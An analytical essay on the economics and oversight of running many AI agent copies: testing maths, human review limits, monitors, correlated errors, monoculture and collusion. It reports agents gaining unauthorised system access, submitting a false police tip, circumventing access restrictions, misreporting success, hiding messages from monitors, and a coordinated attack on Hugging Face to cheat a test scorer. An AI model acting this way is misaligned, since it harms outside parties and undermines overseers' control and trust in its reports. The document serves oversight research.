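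The data still help show how customers respond to lower prices. From January to late November, paid tokens on OpenRouter grew 52-fold while the average price per token fell by 84 per cent, so spending grew 8.4-fold. Models also improved over the year, so cheaper tokens can't explain all of the growth. Since early October, spending has not kept up with token use. OpenRouter suggests that customers may have started to manage costs more carefully, as one would expect if their latest agents were doing less valuable work.

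### How a shortage or a glut changes the number

Signs of a compute shortage were clear in 2026. According to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, Anthropic made subscribers use up their limits faster at busy times and stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI began closing its video service, Sora, as its coding agent reached four million developers a week.

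In a shortage, prices rise until customers stop running the least valuable work. This reduces the number of copies of the best models, but it can increase the total, because customers who can't afford a large model may switch to a small one. For example, a company's chips might be able to run either one million copies of a large model or 20 million of a small one. If 40 per cent of the computing moves from the large model to the small one, the company goes from one million large copies to 600,000 large and eight million small ones.

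In *Ways to think about token pricing*, Evans considers the shortage temporary, citing about a trillion dollars of planned spending on data centres and rapid gains in efficiency. He also notes that the sudden growth in demand in the first half of 2026 came mostly from software development, which he regards as a fairly small market. If other uses grow slowly, the new chips could create a glut.

The effect of a glut of chips depends on how quickly the value of extra copies falls. Suppose the last of one million running copies is worth $4 an hour, and that value halves each time the number of copies quadruples. If a copy costs $1 an hour including the chips, 16 million copies are worth running. Once the company has paid for the chips, a copy costs only 20 cents an hour in electricity. A company that built enough chips for 25 million copies would therefore still use them all, because the last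 copy would be worth 80 cents an hour. But that is less than the full cost of $1, so investors would lose money while customers got cheap agents.

Now suppose the value of one more copy falls to a quarter each time the number of copies doubles. Two million copies are worth running when each costs $1 to run, but only about 4.5 million are worth running at 20 cents. A company with enough chips for 25 million copies would leave more than 80 per cent of those chips idle, and building more would not increase the number of copies it runs.

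## Overseeing a growing number of copies

Running copies need checking as well as hardware. Much like the combined cost of training and inference, the cost of checking has a one-time part and a part that grows with the number of copies. A developer can test a model once before release and apply the results to every copy, but monitoring the copies after release costs more with each one added.

### Testing a model before release

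Copies share weights, so when a developer finds a fault and trains it away, the fault disappears from all of them. More copies therefore justify more testing, though the increase is much smaller than for training. Suppose that a fault appears in a fraction p of sessions and does H dollars of harm each time, that customers will run M sessions, and that a test session costs a dollars. The chance that n tests all miss the fault is about e^(−pn). Another test is worth its cost until

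n = ln(H × p² × M ÷ a) ÷ p

If the fault appears once in 10,000 sessions and does $1,000 of harm each time, and a test costs $1, then 10 million sessions justify about 46,000 tests and 100 million justify about 69,000. Ten times as much use justifies only 50 per cent more testing, whereas ten times as many copies justified 21.5 times as much training in the earlier example. After 46,000 tests the developer already has a 99 per cent chance of having found the fault, and further tests can raise that chance only slightly.

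Testing will probably miss rarer faults. A fault that appears once in a million sessions has about a 4.5 per cent chance of turning up in 46,000 tests, but customers would encounter it about ten times in 10 million sessions.

The formula also holds only if the tests can trigger the fault. Customers give their copies different tools, documents and permissions. A hospital's agent might pass every general test but behave badly when two of the hospital's own procedures conflict, and running more tests without those procedures would not reveal the problem. Staufer and colleagues found safety evaluations of the agent itself, rather than the model behind it, for only four of the 30 products in their index. They used public information, so some of the other developers may have run tests without publishing them.

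A test can also mislead because its setting differs from the real one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude it had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside company's test environment left the connection open. Anthropic thinks the models may have explained away signs that the systems were real. If so, a model's behaviour in a test may depend on whether it treats the setting as a simulation.

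Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) concludes that overseeing agents effectively will require new ways to monitor them after release.

### The arithmetic of human attention

A company that runs 30,000 agents around the clock has about five million agent-hours to oversee each week. One hundred reviewers working 40 hours a week could follow about 0.08 per cent of that activity in real time. Following all of it would take 126,000 reviewers, or 4.2 for every agent.

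However, agents often write faster or slower than people read. An agent writing 50 tokens a second produces about 2,300 words a minute, while a person reads about 240, so the hundred reviewers could read less than 0.01 per cent of the text from 30,000 such agents. The 950 Claude agents that searched biological data for Anthropic averaged only three tokens a second, or about 140 words a minute. If 30,000 agents wrote at that speed, the hundred reviewers could read about 0.14 per cent of their work.

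People can save a lot of time by reading only the result an agent returns. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, agents used interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. For non-technical employees, reading all of their agents' output would take half the working week. If both figures applied to the same people, one hour of reading would cover about 12 hours of agents' work, and 30,000 agents running nonstop would still need about 10,500 full-time readers. A reader who sees only the result could also miss a harmful step the agent took to produce it.

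The amount of work to review can grow quickly, as it has with computer code at Anthropic. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that human review would become the bottleneck in AI development if people couldn't check code as quickly as Claude wrote it. According to Neely's *When agents scale, human-sized systems break first* (2026), Anthropic accepted about 2,500 changes a day into its code in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September. If people had spent ten minutes reviewing each change, the work would have occupied about 52 reviewers in May and 625 in September.

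Agents also spend time waiting for people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that 80 per cent of delays in Anthropic's Claude sessions came from agents waiting for human input. That figure may exaggerate the shortage of human attention because, as Neely (2026) points out in *Human oversight wears out the overseer*, delays measured by the clock include the hours after a person has gone home for the night.

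A common way to ration human attention is to have the agent ask permission before it acts. But Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved about 93 per cent of permission prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number grew.

Anthropic compared human approval with an automated check in a trial with 1,053 paid testers. Unless' *Approval is not oversight* (2026), a blog post by a software company, reports that people caught 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands and the automated check caught 89 per cent. If the two missed commands independently, using both would catch about 90.5 per cent. The human reviewer would add only 1.5 percentage points and would be interrupted for every prompt. Testers may take less care than people protecting their own work, so the gap could be smaller in practice.

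Experienced users seem to supervise agents less by approving each step and more by stepping in when something looks wrong. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. This works only while someone is watching, which becomes harder as one person runs more agents.

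### How many copies one person can supervise

Economists have studied the same limit in companies. In *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), Luis Garicano argued that a firm saves its experts' time by having ordinary workers solve the common problems and pass on only those they can't solve. The number of workers an expert can support then depends on how often they ask for help and how long each answer takes. If a copy meets k problems an hour, passes on a share u of them, and each takes a person h hours to resolve, one person can supervise

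1 ÷ (k × u × h)

copies. With one problem an hour, a tenth of them passed on and six minutes for each answer, that comes to 100 copies. If a better model passes on only a twentieth, the number doubles. But if the copies also work ten times as fast, it falls to 20, because questions arrive ten times as often.

The formula counts only the problems that workers pass on. It works for oversight if copies recognise when they need help, and there is some evidence that they do. Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. However, a copy that wrongly reports success does not ask for help. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misreporting of success in about 2 per cent. At that rate, about 20,000 in a million sessions would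 contain a serious false report that the copy had not flagged to a supervisor.

Adding layers of supervisors lets one person oversee more copies. At 100 copies each, 300 supervisors could oversee 30,000 copies, and three people could oversee the supervisors. If the 300 were also AI copies, the company would need very few people. Oliver Williamson argued in 1967 that each layer loses some control, because subordinates do only part of what their superiors intend. If each layer carries out 90 per cent of the intention above it, 81 per cent of the original intention remains after two layers and 73 per cent after three.

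Human review can also cost more than the work it checks. If a reviewer earns $60 an hour and spends one minute on each hour of a copy's work, the review costs $1. That doubles the cost of a copy that uses $1 an hour of computing. If computing then becomes ten times cheaper, the total falls only from $2 to $1.10, and review makes up more than 90 per cent of it. Unless a company cuts back on checking, it will have fewer copies worth running than if it paid only for computing.

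*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), by Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu, extends this into a theory of the whole economy. They argue that the cost of automating a task falls quickly, while the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly because it depends on human time and experience. Verification then becomes the scarce input. Companies also have an incentive to deploy agents whose work nobody has properly checked, since other people may bear part of the harm.

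The argument that human verification limits the number of copies is strongest for work that is hard to judge, such as a business strategy. Machines can already verify some other work cheaply. In a retrospective analysis, Anthropic found that an automated Claude review of every code change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, so other checks would still be needed for the rest. Automated verification also brings back the division between fixed and running costs, because people can test a monitor once and then use it on every copy. The limit that human verification sets on the number of copies therefore depends largely on how well people can test the monitors.

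### Anthropic's figures for August 2026

About 30,000 agents were active at the same time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform alone, according to Park's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026) ("Anthropic publishes three measures of the pace of AI development inside the company"), a Korean summary of the company's September 2026 measurements. The summary also reports that in August, monitors covered all agents' actions and blocked 0.002 per cent of them, and people carried out about 50 reviews a week.

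If 30,000 agents each took one action a minute around the clock, they would take about 302 million actions a week, and the monitors would block about 6,000 of them. Fifty reviews would cover less than 1 per cent of the blocked actions, even if people reviewed nothing else. At that rate, automated systems must be settling almost every case.

Coverage includes checks made before and after an action, but only those made before can prevent harm. Coverage also doesn't measure how often monitors detect the harmful actions they check. If all 6,000 actions blocked each week were harmful, a detection rate of 89 per cent would mean that about 750 other harmful actions got through each week. A rate of 50 per cent would mean that 6,000 did. A low blocking rate could mean that the agents rarely misbehave or that the monitors rarely detect it. Park says that outsiders would need the monitors' detection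 rate on known misbehaviour, and independent attempts to get past the monitors, to tell the difference.

A coverage figure can also leave out activity that nobody has connected to the monitors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters for dangerous biology did not run on its platforms for collecting human feedback, where about 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody received a list of suspicious conversations to check. Anthropic later searched the stored conversations and found no misuse that gave practical help to an attacker. These were conversations with people, but the same mistake on an agent platform would be equally easy to overlook.

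Human reviewers make mistakes on the cases they do receive. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than its systems could vet them, and people had to decide every case that the automated monitors flagged. The company froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use. It later found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer.

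Anthropic still had people involved in most of its agents' work. By its own grading, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, and none of that work was fully autonomous. An employee working alongside an agent may notice problems that the count of formal reviews leaves out.

It is hard to tell whether Anthropic oversees its agents better or worse than its competitors do. Wheatley reports that Anthropic described its methods in detail so that other laboratories could take the same measurements, but a comparison requires those laboratories to publish their results. The record on agent products is discouraging. Staufer and colleagues looked for 240 pieces of safety information across 30 agents and found that 135 were not public.

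### Monitors use compute too

An automated monitor is usually another AI model, so it needs some of the same chips as the copies it watches. If monitoring adds a fraction m to the compute each copy uses, the number of copies on a given set of chips falls to

1 ÷ (1 + m)

of what it was. With m at 10 per cent, chips that could run a million copies without monitors can run about 909,000 with them, or 9 per cent fewer. In the illustrative company that Dean and Larsen describe, misuse monitors take 4 per cent of all compute and customers' use takes 21 per cent. If the monitors watch only customers, m is about 19 per cent, and the same chips run 16 per cent fewer customer copies than they could without any monitoring.

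A developer can reduce the compute needed for monitoring by checking in stages. Suppose a small monitor checks everything the copies do, using 2 per cent as much compute as they use, and sends the most suspicious 1 per cent to a large monitor, which uses as much compute on each case as the copy did. Together, the two stages add 3 per cent to the compute used. They catch fewer harmful actions than the large monitor would if it checked everything, because it never receives the cases the small one misses. If each monitor catches 90 per cent of the harmful actions that reach it, the pair catches 81 per cent.

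False alarms can use up far more human time than the monitors save. If one in a million of the same 302 million weekly actions were harmful, a monitor that catches 89 per cent of harmful actions would find about 270 a week. If it also raised a false alarm on one harmless action in a thousand, it would produce another 302,000 alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,100 would be real. Investigating them all at five minutes each would take about 630 full-time reviewers. A developer with few reviewers has to make the monitor less sensitive or let another model decide most of the alarms. That second model may miss the same things if it shares the monitor's weights.

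People also use agents to supervise other agents directly. Neely reports that the share of Anthropic's agent sessions spent on "meta work", which includes managing agents, building monitors and checking output, rose from 10 to 22 per cent in six months. If all sessions used equal amounts of compute, a company would need about 15 per cent more sessions to do the same amount of direct work. Some of this extra management may make the other agents productive enough to offset the compute it uses.

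Limiting what a copy can do reduces the monitoring it needs. Every copy inside a secure test environment with no internet connection has fewer ways to cause harm. Building and testing that environment is mostly a fixed cost, like testing the model. But many jobs require access to email, websites or a customer's files, so the developer can't remove every risk without removing much of the copy's value.

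Overseers can usefully concentrate their remaining checks on actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic used Claude to examine about a million actions by customers' agents, and Claude classified only 0.8 per cent as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Reviewing only those would cut the number of reviews by a factor of 125, but it would miss any irreversible action that Claude misclassified.

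### Sampling, missed cases and delay

Checking a sample of sessions costs less than checking all of them, and for some purposes it is nearly as good. A random sample of 8,600 sessions, the number Zhang studied, can measure a problem that occurs in 2 per cent of sessions to within about 0.3 percentage points. The precision is the same whether customers ran one million sessions or 100 million, so the cost of measuring a common problem hardly rises with the number of copies. Zhang's result may not hold for coding agents in general, because the sessions came from a public dataset and one organisation's own agents.

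Sampling is much worse at finding rare problems. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case, a reviewer needs to check about three sessions divided by the problem's frequency, which is 150 sessions for a problem that occurs in 2 per cent of them and 300,000 for one that occurs once in 100,000. Even a sample that measures the problem's frequency perfectly does not prevent cases in the sessions outside it.

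Checks that run after the fact also allow a problem to repeat before anyone notices. The expected number of repeats is

frequency per copy-hour × number of copies × hours until discovery

A fault that occurs once in 100,000 copy-hours would happen about seven times a day among 30,000 copies. If the developer took 60 days to find it, there would be more than 400 cases. With ten times as many copies, the developer would have to find the fault ten times as quickly to keep the number of cases the same.

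In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police received it as an ordinary tip and marked it as spam. Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form among four kinds of unintended action. It also describes cases of Claude getting around a restriction to reach data that required payment or an access token. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

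A review two months later came too late to recall the false tip, though it could help prevent another. Before the summer's incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews after the fact and on only a sample of evaluation transcripts. An action outside the sample could go unnoticed until someone searched for it specifically. Anthropic has since added a monitor that can block an attempted escape from a test environment, end the task and alert a person. It also suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations in October.

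Checking each action before allowing it slows the work slightly. If an agent acts once a minute and each check takes two seconds, the agent completes about 3 per cent fewer actions. That small delay is worth accepting to prevent a serious error, but a check that waits for a person could leave the agent idle for hours while its working memory still takes up space on the chips.

### Counting agents from outside

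Outsiders know little about how many agents are running, and developers don't have a full count either. Customers can build many kinds of agent on the same model, and an agent may hand parts of its work to dozens of others. Anthropic says it can't reliably group the requests it receives from other companies' software into agent sessions. A customer's staff may also review an agent's work where Anthropic can't see it, so Anthropic's records could understate human oversight.

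*The Invisible Economy* (Chopra, 2025) proposed an "agentic census" that would identify agents, record their abilities and track how they affect human jobs. Its main argument is that without public data, only the companies that build agents will be able to see economic disruption coming. Chopra's demonstration estimated that automation could affect $12.8 billion of economic activity and 116,000 workers in North Carolina. Those figures measure work that agents might do, not the number of agents running in the state.

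Any count of copies would have to account for how briefly each one exists. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds. If a million copies ran at any moment and each lasted 45 seconds, about 1.9 billion would start every day. Registering them at a tenth of a cent each would cost $1.9 million a day, compared with $24 million to run them at $1 an hour each. It would be far cheaper to register the companies and products that run agents and have each company report its peak and average number of active copies.

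*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) considers three measures that could give more detail: identifiers that show which agent is involved in an interaction, real-time monitoring, and logs of what agents do. An identifier would have helped the Philadelphia police see that the tip came from an AI system and contact its developer. The paper also discusses risks to privacy and the concentration of power. Identifiers and logs can reveal sensitive things about the people using agents, such as an illness or a planned lawsuit, and a central store of them would give its owner considerable power.

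A company could publish the number of agents running, the share of actions its monitors check and the time it takes to find a problem, without releasing any conversations. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures of this kind for AI research, including whether oversight keeps up with the pace of automated work. The records of chip use that Dean and Larsen want companies to keep could also support a rough count of copies, but they would miss copies that people run on their own machines using downloaded open weights.

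Companies also object that disclosure could help their rivals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much this concern can limit public knowledge, even when an outside evaluator sees internal data. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made the cuts, but readers could not check much of the reasoning.

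Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to its own risk assessment teams', and to have them verify safety practices and report incidents. The evaluators could check a count of agents or a detection rate without publishing customers' data or the company's research. The public would then have to trust the evaluators, and would have better reason to if their organisations did not depend on Anthropic for money or continued access.

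## Risks that come from many copies of one model

Checking each copy separately can miss harms that occur when copies act together or all make the same mistake. Some of these risks grow with the number of copies, whichever models they run on. Others arise because the copies share weights, and using different models may reduce them.

Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies that each process one invoice a day. If each copy makes a random mistake on 1 per cent of its invoices, the company has about 100 wrong invoices every day. If the copies instead get everything right for 99 days and then all misread the same new tax rule on the hundredth, the average is still 100 a day. But if the company employs only enough people to correct 100 invoices a day, they can't correct 10,000 at once.

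When many copies are running, rare behaviour is likely to appear in at least one of them, and a single case can then affect many others. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which one malicious image spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents. If every affected agent passed the image to one new agent each round, it would reach a million agents in 20 rounds. Shared weights make this spread easier, because an input that works on one copy will probably work on the rest.

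### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues divide failures among groups of agents into three types. Miscoordination happens when agents have the same goal but act in incompatible ways. Conflict happens when agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for any. Collusion happens when agents cooperate in ways people did not want, such as sellers keeping prices high.

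Miscoordination can come from differences between models. In one experiment, researchers trained one version of GPT-3.5 to pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, following Indian rules. Together, the two versions failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while versions without this training failed in two.

Identical copies can also interfere with each other. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that two copies of a model tend to choose the same action, which helps when they need to match but hurts when they need to do different things. Two copies that each pick one of two jobs at random will clash half the time, but if they reason their way to the same choice, they will clash every time. Numbering the copies and assigning jobs by number solves the problem.

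Sharing weights doesn't prevent conflict, because copies may work for customers with opposing interests. Hammond and colleagues imagine AI assistants that reserve a table at every restaurant in town so that their users can decide later. One assistant doing this would be a nuisance, but thousands could leave most people unable to book. In a test of 15 models that had to share fish stocks, pastures or a limit on pollution, the best model avoided exhausting the resource in only 54 per cent of runs.

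Collusion doesn't require advanced AI. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, profit margins rose by 28 per cent in markets with two stations and by 9 per cent across all markets with competition. Language models can also hide messages in ordinary text to get them past a monitor. GPT-4 did this undetected 26 per cent of the time in one experiment, and models did better when they shared background knowledge that the monitor lacked. Copies of one model share all the knowledge in their weights, so a monitor built on the same model would at least have that knowledge too.

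### Why adding copies stops averaging out errors

If three independent reviewers each make the wrong decision 10 per cent of the time, the chance that at least two of them are wrong is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8 per cent. Three identical reviewers are always right or wrong together, so their majority is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Most groups are somewhere in between. Suppose that reviewers act as one on 68 per cent of cases and independently on the rest. Three of them reach a wrong majority about 7.7 per cent of the time, and nine of them still do so 6.8 per cent of the time.

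The same thing happens with financial losses. Suppose each copy's loss has variance σ² (a measure of how widely it varies) and that any two copies' losses have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the total loss for N copies is

N × σ² × [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

and the variance of the average loss per copy is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ N]

If the correlation between copies, ρ, is 0, the average becomes steadily more predictable as the number of copies, N, grows. If ρ is positive, the variance of the average never falls below ρ × σ², however many copies there are.

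The table applies this to 10,000 copies that each have a 1 per cent chance of losing $1,000 in a month. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures how far the total typically differs from its expected value.

| Correlation between copies | Expected total loss | Standard deviation of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| 0.01 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 0.1 | $100,000 | $315,000 |
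| 1 | $100,000 | $995,000 |

A correlation of 0.01 between copies makes the total ten times as variable. A developer would have trouble detecting a correlation this small in a test with a few copies, but it has a large effect when there are thousands.

Another way to express this is that N correlated copies are worth

N ÷ [1 + (N − 1) × ρ]

independent ones, which can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.68 between the errors of agents running the same model. Ten such agents are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters, and 10,000 would be worth about 1.5. In the experiment, a market of ten agents was right 67.6 per cent of the time and a single agent 70.2 per cent, a difference within the margin of error. The correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.83 between model families, so some models' copies vary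 more than others'.

### How alike different models are

Errors remain correlated even when some copies are replaced with another company's model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent. Models from the same company made more similar errors. Accurate models also made especially similar errors, even when their makers and designs differed.

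Part of this agreement may come from the questions. Some have one wrong answer that is much more tempting than the others, and if the answer key is wrong, two good models will both be marked wrong for giving the right answer. That could make the most accurate models look more alike than they are, though it probably can't explain all of the agreement above chance.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. I don't think those figures show that the models share many flaws, because two excellent forecasters who both gave an event a 20 per cent chance would both be far off if it happened. The correlation still matters to someone who relies on the forecasts, because consulting a second model offers little protection against a surprise.

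Similarity between models also weakens their ability to check each other. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked nine models to judge 39 models' answers to difficult questions, without showing the judges the correct answers. One judge, a large model in Alibaba's Qwen family, marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 per cent of a large Llama model's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model scored 51 per cent and the small Qwen model 41 per cent.

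To measure similarity, Goel and colleagues started from

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions. If two models with the same accuracy do so on 91 per cent of questions, their similarity is 0.5. The study's measure also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

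In one study, all nine AI judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. The study also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. The models tested are now old, so the exact numbers may not apply to current models, but the trend is a reason not to assume that better models will be more independent checkers.

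### When everyone uses the same adviser

Monoculture, the growing of a single crop variety, lets one disease destroy a whole harvest. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that a shared algorithm can do harm even without a shock like a crop disease. They consider two firms that hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking.

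Suppose only one of three candidates is good. A firm's own recruiter ranks that person first 60 per cent of the time, and the algorithm does so 70 per cent of the time. When either fails to, the good candidate is equally likely to be ranked second or third. The table shows each firm's chance of hiring the good candidate.

| Choice | Firm A's chance | Firm B's chance | Either firm |
|---|---|---|---|
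| Both use their own recruiters | 44% | 44% | 88% |
| Only firm A uses the algorithm | 50.5% | 40.5% | 91% |
| Both use the algorithm | 42.5% | 42.5% | 85% |

If two firms can hire using either their own recruiters or the same algorithm, and each does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, both will adopt it. Yet both can end up worse off than when they used recruiters, because the firm that hires second takes the next name from the same ranking, errors included, instead of using a separate ranking that may correct the first firm's mistake.

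The loss disappears in this example if the algorithm is right at least 76 per cent of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. That conclusion is about the total value of the people hired, so individual applicants may still suffer.

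If 20 firms each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job and all use one model's ranking, three-quarters of applicants get no interview anywhere. If each firm instead chose independently at random, about 0.3 per cent would get none. Kim, Garg and colleagues simulated firms that each pick a language model at random, and about 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, far fewer than with one shared model but far more than with independent choices. Some applicants may gain from a shared ranking, because those with several offers can choose between them. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes earlier research finding that monoculture can help applicants find a suitable match but makes results much less predictable for those at high risk of rejection.

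### Do copies cooperate more with each other?

There is a theoretical reason to expect copies to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each do better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator 0. If a player believes that the other will make the same choice with probability p, it expects

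3p from cooperating, and 5 − 4p from defecting

Cooperation looks better when p, the chance that both players make the same choice, is above about 71 per cent, and a copy might reasonably expect to match another copy more often than that. This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, which treats a player's own choice as evidence about the other's. Critics reply that one player's choice doesn't cause the other's, so each should still defect.

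Actual models don't follow a single rule. *CoopEval* (2026) found that every modern model it tested always defected in the basic versions of such games. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, the larger models always cooperated with their own copies and with each other, but when any of them played a smaller model that usually defected, both sides ended up defecting. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), telling models how similar the other player was to them could make them cooperate, but the effect varied greatly between models.

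Experiments on collusion give stronger evidence that shared weights matter. In *More than Independent* (2026), copies of a model took a quiz under instructions not to share answers. They could still pass answers through a shared wiki if they happened to choose the same page titles, and nobody told them that the other players were copies. Across five models, the average collusion rate rose from 17 per cent in pairs to 56 per cent among 128 copies. Groups that mixed models colluded less than the average for their members' models, because each model formed its own community.

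Collusion rates in groups of up to 16 copies were within about two percentage points of those predicted from the behaviour of pairs. Groups of 32 or more colluded more than predicted, because later copies could see which titles to use from pages that earlier copies had written. A developer that tests only pairs or small groups would therefore underestimate collusion in a large deployment.

More copies can make collusion easier or harder, depending on how many of them it needs. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two agents that cared about future profits charged 22 per cent above the competitive price. The markup was 36 per cent with three agents, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. Collusion probably weakened beyond three agents because a single seller can spoil a price agreement by undercutting the others. A copy looking for a quiz answer, by contrast, needs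 only one other copy to have posted it, so more copies make it easier to find.

Price collusion was weaker when firms used different models, but a little variety may not be enough. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) found that only a market in which every firm used a different model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Some models were also more prone to collude than others, so a market where every firm uses a model less prone to collude could have lower prices than a mixed one.

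### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to isolate them from one another. Many of the agents that caused trouble had impossible tasks.

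One agent left a request for help on a shared internal service, and others found it. Over about five days, roughly 1,200 agents used this improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They attacked mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the scorer did not include the check the agents were trying to defeat, so the attack did not improve their scores.

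The large number of agents contributed in several ways. With so many running, only one had to start the message board, and more than 50 had joined within a few hours. They then divided the work and pooled the computing power of their separate test runs. METR concluded that the group reached milestones no agent could have reached alone, often because some agents ran experiments that might make them fail their own tasks. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

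The group was far from perfectly organised. Some agents blocked others' work and ignored requests to pause. They also pressured each other. When one agent stopped because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, another posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

Shared weights probably contributed too. A single unreleased research model drove most of the activity, and OpenAI thinks that training the model to work in teams gave it the habit of contacting other agents without permission. Every copy would have had this habit. But copies of another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part, so a mixture of models would not necessarily have prevented the attack.

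METR warns that it relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse much of the material, and that its data left out a small part of the activity. The counts are therefore approximate. But the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and errors of this kind seem unlikely to change the main findings.

This was collusion under Hammond and colleagues' definitions, although nobody had set the agents against each other. A monitor that checked each message separately might have detected only a request for help or a shared file. OpenAI had noticed some message-board activity in late May, but the people who led the response to a related security problem in early July did not know how significant that activity was. An alert on 19 July led to the discovery.

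### The case for a single model

After the incident, OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights, which stopped anyone from starting new copies. The main safety advantage of having many copies of one model is that the developer can test, correct or withdraw a single file. With five separately trained models, it has to find and fix the faults of each. The advantage disappears if the weights are public, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

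A quick correction can also introduce a fault into every copy at once. A faulty update sent to 100,000 copies overnight affects all of them, but releasing it to 1 per cent of them for the first day limits the fault to 1,000 copies that day. Hammond and colleagues recommend gradual release, monitoring for correlated behaviour, and using a variety of models.

Similarity can also make well-behaved copies safer. The experiment with American and Indian driving rules suggests that self-driving cars running the same model may make compatible choices in an emergency and avoid a crash, even without time to communicate. This is the tendency that helped copies find the same wiki pages. The benefit depends on the model having good aims, because copies of a badly trained model could coordinate just as easily.

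Besides leaving less money to train each model well, variety means that some copies will run on a model worse than the best one. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), models played Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players have limited information. Teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points, teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3, and mixed teams scored in between. This preliminary result suggests that different models can still cooperate, but that replacing a good player with a weaker one lowers the score.

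### When variety helps

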